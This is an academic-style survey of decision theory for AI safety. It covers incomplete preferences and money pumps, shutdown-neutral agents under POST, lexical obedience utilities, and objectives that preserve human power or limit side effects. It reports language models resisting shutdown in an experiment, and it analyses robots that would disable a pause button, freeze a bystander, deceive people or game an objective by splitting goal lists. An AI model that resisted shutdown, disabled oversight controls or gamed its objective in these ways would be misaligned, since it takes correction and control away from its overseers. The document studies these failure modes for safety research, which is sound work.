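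The policy also needs an exception for bad luck. Suppose she gives up the fast coast train for the mountain train, the railway then cancels the mountain train, and only the slow coast train and the city train remain. Both are worse than the fast coast train, so the policy as stated forbids both.

The policy allows swaps that no single weighted average of the two columns would justify, so following it isn't the same as completing her preferences with such an average as she goes along. Someone who maximises a weighted average would take the mountain train over the fast coast train only if the coast column had at most 3/7 of the weight, and would then refuse the slow coast train too. Suppose she is next offered a coach to the coast that scores (8, 4). The policy allows her to take it because the fast train doesn't beat it, but a maximiser would take it only if the coast column had at least 5/11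 of the weight. Since 5/11 is more than 3/7, no single weight fits both swaps.

Such inconsistency can leave her worse off if she travels often and the scores add up. Suppose she chooses the mountain train over the fast coast train on four trips, and the coach over the mountain train on another five. Her total is (48, 56). The opposite choice each time would have given her (50, 57), which is better by both standards.

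No single trip violated the policy. To avoid the loss, she has to apply the policy to her running total, so she must remember past offers as well as past trips. A maximiser with a fixed weight avoids the loss without any memory, but has to choose a weight.

### Agents that don't resist shutdown

Thornley has proposed using gaps in an agent's preferences to build AI systems that people can switch off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes Thornley's requirements for such an agent. It should shut down when someone presses a button, should not try to prevent or cause the button press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause it if it has the opposite preference.

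The proposed remedy is to remove the preference. An agent satisfies *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST) if it prefers one trajectory to another only when both have the same length.

An agent that cares about its task can't satisfy POST by being indifferent between games of different lengths. Suppose it were indifferent between a short game with one coin and a long game with one coin. If it prefers two coins to one in a long game, then by transitivity it prefers the long game with two coins to the short game with one, which POST forbids. Its lack of preference between games of different lengths must therefore be a gap. These gaps also expose the agent to the money pump, since it could swap a long game with two coins for a short game, then swap the short game for a long one with one coin.

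Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents on coin-collecting games of this kind in 2026. They scored each agent on two quantities:

- *Neutrality* is the entropy of the game's length, which is highest when the agent makes all available lengths equally likely.
- *Usefulness* is the number of coins collected as a share of the most the agent could have expected to collect in a game of that length, averaged over the lengths.

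The agents learned to score close to the maximum on both measures. Thorstad objects that neutral agents can collect far fewer coins than ordinary ones. Suppose a game lasts two steps and offers one coin, but moving onto a button extends it to five steps and offers 100 coins. An agent that always extends the game collects 100. A perfectly neutral agent extends it half the time and collects 50.5 on average, yet its Usefulness is also 1. Thorstad calls such losses a *safety tax* and points out that they can grow without limit. He compares the agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that he'll be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, and ignores that paying affects his chance of going to jail.

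Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that Usefulness differs from ordinary usefulness. The loss is partly intended, because an agent that extends its run to collect more coins has the same reason to stop someone from ending it. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown otherwise, and Thorstad thinks the case for expecting catastrophic resistance is incomplete.

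He discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned 13 language models that continuing with a list of maths problems would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the models were instructed to allow shutdown, the rates fell to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Another team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. These models date from 2025 and nothing serious was at stake, so the results are weak evidence about what later systems would do in a crisis.

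### Giving obedience strict priority

Benavoli and colleagues give up a different axiom to solve the shutdown problem. They start with an agent whose utility is the value of its tasks plus a bonus for obeying the instruction to shut down or stay on. If each task is worth at most 10, a bonus of 15 makes the agent obey when one task is at stake, but not when disobeying would let it complete two tasks worth 20 in total. No finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus makes the agent's utility infinite whenever it obeys, so an obedient agent no longer prefers good work to bad.

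They therefore use *lexical* utilities. The agent compares options by obedience first and considers its tasks only to break ties. This ranking covers every pair of options, but it violates continuity because no improvement in task performance can make up for any loss of obedience.

Strict priority causes trouble when results are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that an agent with "do not kill" at the top of its list might refuse to drive, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider "shut down when told" clear enough to avoid most of this difficulty, as long as something safe takes over, as a pilot does when an autopilot switches off. But if the agent is unsure whether a shutdown will succeed, under strict priority it would sacrifice any amount of work for a tiny increase in the chance of success. The model also treats the person's instruction as given,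 so it doesn't cover an agent that influences that instruction.

### Can an optimiser recognise a gap?

Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't recognise incommensurable options. An agent that maximises a weighted sum gives every option a number, so it can compare any two. An agent that computes a Pareto frontier leaves some options unranked, but the frontier doesn't show whether they are incommensurable. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be on it, although nobody finds that choice hard. So can a basket of three apples and four oranges and a basket of one apple and seven oranges, for a shopper who considers them exactly equal. An agent that chooses each option half the time provides no better evidence of incommensurability, because the options could also be equally good or the agent could lack information about them.

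Training data usually hides gaps as well, since people who compare two answers from a language model normally have to pick one. Benavoli and colleagues model a person with two utility functions who resolves such choices with a weight that varies randomly around her usual one. To an observer who assumes a single utility function with random errors, the size of her errors is proportional to

|Δ₁ − Δ₂|

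where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences between the two options under her two functions. For the slow coast train and the mountain train this is |7 − (−7)| = 14, while for the two coast trains it is |1 − 1| = 0. The traveller therefore looks erratic exactly where her standards conflict.

In their model, an AI assistant can either act or defer to a person. If it treats its estimate of her utility as certain, it never defers to her when she seems to make errors. If she can answer "incomparable" and is otherwise rational, deferring to her is never dominated. This doesn't guarantee that the assistant will defer, because other actions may be undominated too.

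Wang doubts that surveys could collect such answers on a large scale, because people would have to distinguish incommensurability from indifference and from uncertainty. He suggests an *ensemble* of reward models, each with slightly different weights. The agent prefers one option if every model scores it higher, is indifferent if every model scores the options equally, and otherwise treats the choice as hard. This is a multi-utility representation with a limited range of weights. Since each model is an ordinary scalar reward, Wang's objection applies to agents that optimise one score or list a frontier, but not to every system built from optimisers.

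The range of weights determines which choices count as hard. If the models give the traveller's coast column between 45% and 55% of the weight, the slow coast train scores higher than the mountains in some models and lower in others, but the fast coast train scores higher than the mountains in all of them. If the range is 40% to 60%, each train scores higher than the mountains in some models and lower in others. Someone has to choose the range, just as someone has to choose the weights for a single score.

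Recognising a hard choice also doesn't resolve it. Wang thinks it's fine to pick arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, but not between the two courses open to Sartre's student, who can deliberate until he forms a preference. An AI agent would have to change its own objectives to do the same. It can't always hand the choice to a person, and a driverless car that did so at every hard choice would be dangerous.

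### From gaps to a value for flexibility

Kreps inferred a person's possible tastes from her ranking of menus. Kraus and Sagi (1999), in *Inter-temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, start instead with a person who can rank menus today but can only partly rank the options she will choose from tomorrow. Her partial ranking satisfies independence and continuity, so it has a multi-utility representation. They then add a condition of consistency over time. She must prefer menu F to menu G today if, in tomorrow's partial ranking,

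- everything in G has a counterpart in F that is at least as good;
- one of G's unbeaten options has a counterpart in F that is strictly better.

To see why this makes flexibility valuable, compare a menu of the slow coast train and the mountain train with a menu of the slow coast train alone:

1. Add an uncomfortable mountain train that scores (1, 8) to the smaller menu. By a weak version of the condition, this can't make the menu worse.
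2. The uncomfortable train is unbeaten in its menu, because it has a gap with the slow coast train.
3. The ordinary mountain train, at (2, 9), beats it. The larger menu is therefore strictly better than the smaller one, even with the uncomfortable train added.

She therefore strictly prefers having both trains to having only the slow coast train. The same argument with an uncomfortable coast train shows that she prefers having both to having only the mountain train. If she ranked the slow coast train above the mountain train by both standards, step 2 would fail and adding the mountain train would gain her nothing.

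Kraus and Sagi prove that the value of a menu rises with the highest expected utility it offers under each of tomorrow's utility functions, including their weighted averages. If tomorrow's ranking is complete, there is only one such function and the theory reduces to the standard one, in which a menu is as good as its best option. The theory excludes people who would rather have fewer options, such as some dieters.

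The theorem doesn't determine how much flexibility is worth. The value of a menu need not be a weighted sum over the utility functions, so she doesn't have to assign probabilities to her future tastes. If she does use a weighted sum, the value of flexibility depends on the weights. With equal weight on the two columns and none on their averages, the pair of trains is worth 9 and the best commitment is worth 5.5, so flexibility is worth 3.5. If she spreads the weight evenly over all the averages, the pair is worth 7.25 and the best commitment is still worth 5.5, so flexibility is worth 1.75.

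Kraus and Sagi's condition excludes the case with weight only on the two columns, and they admit that this may be too strict. They imagine someone who tomorrow will strongly prefer either a Shakespeare play or a comic opera. Her menu contains both, along with every gamble between them. Their condition requires her to value adding a gamble that gives a tiny chance of $10,000 and otherwise the play or the opera with equal chances, because it beats an even gamble between the two shows. But she would never choose either gamble over the show she prefers. They suggest a narrower definition of "unbeaten" that leaves out such gambles, which would let her put all the weight on her two extreme moods.

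## How agents behave when the size of a set is the objective

An agent can use the size of a set of options in three ways. It can try to enlarge its own set, try to enlarge someone else's, or do some other task while limiting how much it changes what is attainable.

### An agent that collects options

Suppose an agent at a train station scores each hour by the number of destinations it has reached or can still reach. One-way trains leave every hour for the coast, the mountains and the city. An hour at the station scores 3 and an hour after boarding scores 1, so the agent never boards. A traveller who keeps her options open because she is unsure which destination she prefers would board once she knew.

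The agent does travel if there are more options elsewhere. If the city had five onward trains, the agent would go there for the connections and then stay at the station.

A final date removes the agent's reason to wait, but the agent still has no reason to board a train. After the last trains leave, it has one option whether or not it boarded, so it is indifferent between the three destinations and staying on the platform.

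An added payoff can make the agent board. Suppose it gets 9 for boarding the coast train and an hourly bonus of λ for each open option, and it discounts the future by 10% an hour. Waiting earns 2λ more per hour than having left, which comes to 20λ after discounting if it waits forever. If λ is below 0.45, the agent boards at once. If λ is above 0.45, it never boards unless there is a last train, which it takes.

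### Keeping options open for someone else

Keeping options open conflicts less with using them when one party keeps the options and another chooses among them. A robot that runs the station can protect the traveller's choice of trains and leave the boarding to her. But if the robot tried to maximize the number of trains at the platform, it would do best by never letting them leave. Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power avoids this because it depends on how likely she is to attain each possible goal, and how soon, so a train that never leaves adds nothing to it.

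Suppose her possible goals are to be at the coast, in the mountains, in the city or still at the station. Every journey takes a day, and once the trains have gone she has nothing left to choose. With a discount factor of 0.9 a day and ζ = 2, her power in bits is:

| Timetable | Today | Tomorrow | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains leave today | 1.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Trains leave tomorrow | 1.57 | 1.78 | 0 |
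| Trains never leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that considers only today lets the trains go. A robot that also counts later days gains from some delay, but not from endless delay. The incentive to delay is weaker if the traveller finds new choices at her destination.

### Adding up power across people and over time

Heitzig and Potham combine the individual power I_h of each person h into a single score for the present:

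P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI_h)

The positive parameter ξ sets the aversion to inequality. One axiom behind the formula requires the score to rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one. Another requires the score to stay the same when an all-powerful person is added.

Suppose two people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so P is 0. If one of them loses her only bit, her term rises to 1 and P falls below 0, whatever the other person gains. But with three people, taking one person's last bit raises P if the other two each go from 1 bit to more than 2. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to k other people with 1 bit each can make up for such a loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person's last bit against gains to a million others requires a ξ of about 20.

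Long-term power adds up the present scores P_t:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ^t 2^(−ηP_t))^ρ]

Here γ is the robot's discount factor, η penalises uneven power over time, and ρ penalises uncertainty. With η = 1, a person with 1 bit of power on each of two days contributes 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 to the inner sum before discounting. A person with 0 bits on the first day and 2 on the second contributes 1 + 1/4 = 1.25, which is worse. The axioms for these two steps also permit formulas that are neutral towards uneven or uncertain power, or that favour it. Heitzig and Potham choose formulas that penalise both because they want the robot to reduce both.

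For the timetable, with γ = 0.9 and the other three parameters set to 1, L is highest if the trains leave on the ninth day.

The robot chooses its actions at random, taking action a with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ(a)), where the score Q(a) is the long-term power that follows the action, in bits. With β = 5, an action that scores 1 bit higher than another is 32 times as likely. The randomness is meant to keep the robot from driving the world to an extreme when the score misses some aspect of power. A lower β gives more protection against such errors, but it also makes the robot more likely to take actions that are disempowering by its own measure.

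### What the robot would do

The predictions about this robot rest on very different kinds of support:

| Behaviour | Support | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a limited menu | Proof | One person, with a known tendency to err |
| Asks for confirmation, then obeys | Proof and numerical solution | One person, and a robot that ignores her later power |
| Commits in advance to how it will respond | Proof | One perfectly rational person, and a robot that always takes the best action |
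| Allows a pause button but not a destroy button | Proof for some parameter values | One person, with fixed chances of pressing each |
| Shares resources, follows social norms, withholds dangerous tools | Informal argument | – |
| Fetches a key and opens a door | Five simulated runs | One person on one small grid |

A person who sometimes picks the wrong option does so more often as the menu grows. If the option she wants has weight e^b and each other option has weight 1, the best menu has (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. With b = 3 and the recommended ζ = 2, the robot limits the menu to 19 options, and she picks the one she wants only 53% of the time. With ζ = 5, it would limit the menu to five, and she would pick the one she wants 83% of the time.

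Suppose a person gives a robot the wrong order 10% of the time and loses 1% of a goal's value for each step of delay. If the robot obeys at once, her capability for each goal is 0.89. Asking her to confirm once raises this to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly. The robot therefore asks once and then obeys.

In this proof, the robot commits in advance to obeying after a fixed number of confirmations, and it doesn't care about her power at later steps. These assumptions remove the incentive to delay that appeared in the timetable. Heitzig and Potham argue that the robot will obey eventually in any case, because otherwise she could never have attained the goal. The result still depends on the commitment being binding, because their argument gives the robot a good reason to promise obedience but a weaker reason to keep the promise. Q(a) depends only on what follows an action, and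 carrying out an irreversible order may leave her with fewer choices than asking again.

A working pause button gives a person 1 extra bit of power, but while the robot is paused she loses the d bits that its help is worth. In Heitzig and Potham's example with d = 10, the robot leaves the button on if she uses it in less than about one step in 11. However, their proof scores a power of y bits as y^(−ξη), while their formula for L gives 2^(−ξηy). Using the formula, with ξη = 1 and γ close to 1, the limit is about 1/(2^d − 1), or one step in a thousand for d = 10. A robot that assigns a high value to its help would therefore disable the pause button unless she hardly ever used it. The result for the destroy button is less surprising, because destruction makes the loss of help permanent.

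If a robot divides four units of a resource between two people, and each unit gives its owner 1 bit, an equal split gives P = 1 and a three-to-one split gives P = 0.68. The robot therefore prefers the equal split. It may still give everything to one person if a small share is useless, as when the units are parts of a single machine.

People plan around the norms they expect others to follow, such as which side to pass on. A robot that broke such a norm would make their plans fail and reduce their power.

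*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) tested an earlier version of the objective. A simulated person stood behind a locked door on a grid, and every open square counted as one of her possible goals. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside, although it didn't know which square she wanted. This shows that the objective can produce useful help without a model of anyone's actual goal. The experiment didn't test obedience, correction or fairness, because the person gave no orders and nobody else was on the grid.

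### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander. A user and a bystander walked to changing goals on a 5 × 5 grid, and boxes blocked their way. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment, here the information that her actions actually carried about the state three steps later. Others inferred her goal and helped her reach it. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random:

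| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. In another, it left him trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. When the goal-inferring assistant could freeze the bystander, it did so whenever he moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated his movements as noise. The empowerment maximiser assumed that he moved at random, so it had less reason to freeze him.

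The 96% is strong evidence of a systematic effect. The rates near 50% are harder to interpret, since an assistant equally likely to help or hurt the bystander would score about the same.

Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, using 106 layouts in which the original objective had disempowered the bystander. Maximising the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. A plain sum also lets a large gain for the user outweigh the loss of the bystander's last bit of empowerment. With two people and ξ = 1, P would not allow that, but this experiment didn't test P.

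### Limiting changes to what is attainable

A set measure can limit the side effects of a robot pursuing an ordinary task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty from the task reward at each step. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, the state the world would be in if the robot had not interfered.

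Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is 1 if the robot is already at y, falls with the number of steps needed to get there, and is 0 if y is out of reach. *Relative reachability* is the average loss over all states y:

d_RR = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where |S| is the number of states. Suppose the only things that can change are some vases, each whole or broken, and delay doesn't matter. Breaking one vase puts half of all the states out of reach, so the penalty is 1/2. Breaking two gives 3/4, and breaking three gives 7/8. An older method penalised only the loss of the baseline state itself, so it gave the maximum penalty of 1 for a single vase and had no reason to spare the others. Relative reachability does better, but the first vase still costs more than all the later ones together.

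Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli replaced states with reward functions in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the robot could still collect under auxiliary reward i after taking action a, and let a₀ be doing nothing. The robot maximises

R(s, a) − (λ/Z) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where R is now the task reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the scale Z can be the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, a₀). Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, each worth 10 if the robot does nothing. Breaking a vase lowers one of them to 4, and picking up a master key raises one to 16. Both changes cost 6/20 = 0.3 times λ. Relative reachability would ignore the key, because it counts only losses. Penalising gains as well discourages the robot from collecting options for itself.

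### Baselines and later work

The choice of baseline causes problems of its own. Krakovna and colleagues describe three:

- If the baseline is the starting state, the robot may stop other people from changing anything. In a restaurant with a conveyor belt, it takes a dish off the belt so that a customer can't eat it.
- If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, it may undo its own work. Paid to lift a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks, it collects the reward and puts the vase back.
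- If the baseline is doing nothing for just the latest step, both incentives disappear. But the penalty must also look ahead, or the robot could put a vase on the belt and escape blame when it breaks later.

In their grid worlds, relative reachability and attainable utility both avoided the bad behaviour with the third baseline. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which reprints the work on attainable utility, reports that even randomly generated auxiliary rewards made agents cautious, and that the agents still did their tasks. The environments were tiny, so the results are best read as demonstrations of the idea.

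Later work changed both the penalty and whose options it protects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions. It also adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes after finitely many steps. Heitzig and Potham object that the original penalties measure what the robot can attain rather than what people can. If a robot locks someone out of a room and keeps the key, it can still reach everything, so relative reachability registers almost no loss. Heitzig and Potham's measure combines reachability with attainable utility and applies the combination to people.

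### How the objective can go wrong

A robot that maximises capability can raise its score without helping anyone if it can influence its list of goals. If someone can reach only the coast, splitting that goal into 16 versions, one for each seat on the train, raises her power from 0 to as much as 4 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* acknowledges this problem and leaves the remedy to a companion paper. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general. They also warn that training could produce "convenient" models and goal sets, and call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

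Options that nobody understands are a problem mainly for channel capacity, because individual power doesn't count an option that the person, as modelled, would fail to use. But a robot that does research to help people may make discoveries that only it can apply, and so gain more power than they do. Heitzig and Potham question whether this is harmful if people's power also grows.

Dangerous options count as gains too, since being able to poison a reservoir is one more attainable goal. They reply that the robot will hand over a dangerous tool only if it expects that the person most probably won't harm herself with it, and will be even more reluctant if she could harm others. The formula can make the robot extremely cautious. Suppose a person has 10 bits of power, a tool would add 1 bit, and death would leave her with 0. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99 and the other parameters of L at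 1, the robot refuses her the tool if it adds more than about a 1 in 200,000 chance of death each year. This caution depends on keeping the dead in the sum Σ 2^(−ξI_h). If they were left out, the formula would treat them like people with unlimited power, who also add nothing to the sum.

All these calculations rely on a model of how people behave. If b is 2 but the robot's model puts it at 3, the robot offers 19 options instead of six, and the person picks correctly only 29% of the time. The robot may also mislead people about one another. If everyone would cooperate only if they falsely believed the others would, deceiving them raises the total. Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts, but this penalty also requires an accurate model.

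### Compared with a wrong utility function

A scalar maximiser with the wrong utility function has no reason to allow for correction. If a robot mistakes the mountain-lover for a coast-lover, it puts her on the fast coast train. If it sent her to Station B instead, she could correct the mistake. As in the traveller's own calculation, B is the better choice unless the robot is more than 6/7 sure that she is a coast-lover.

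This advantage disappears when the set itself is wrong. A robot whose list of goals omits the city may let the city train close, which leaves a traveller who loves cities no better off than a wrong utility function would. A robot that maximises a badly chosen count may also trade away the options she needs, like the robot that gave a person switches instead of doors.

Attainable utility preservation depends less on having the right list, because it restrains the robot instead of giving it something to maximise. It is meant to keep the correct task achievable after someone notices that the reward was wrong. But a robot that does nothing incurs no penalty, so the penalty's weight, λ, has to be small enough for the robot to be useful and large enough to stop it from doing damage.
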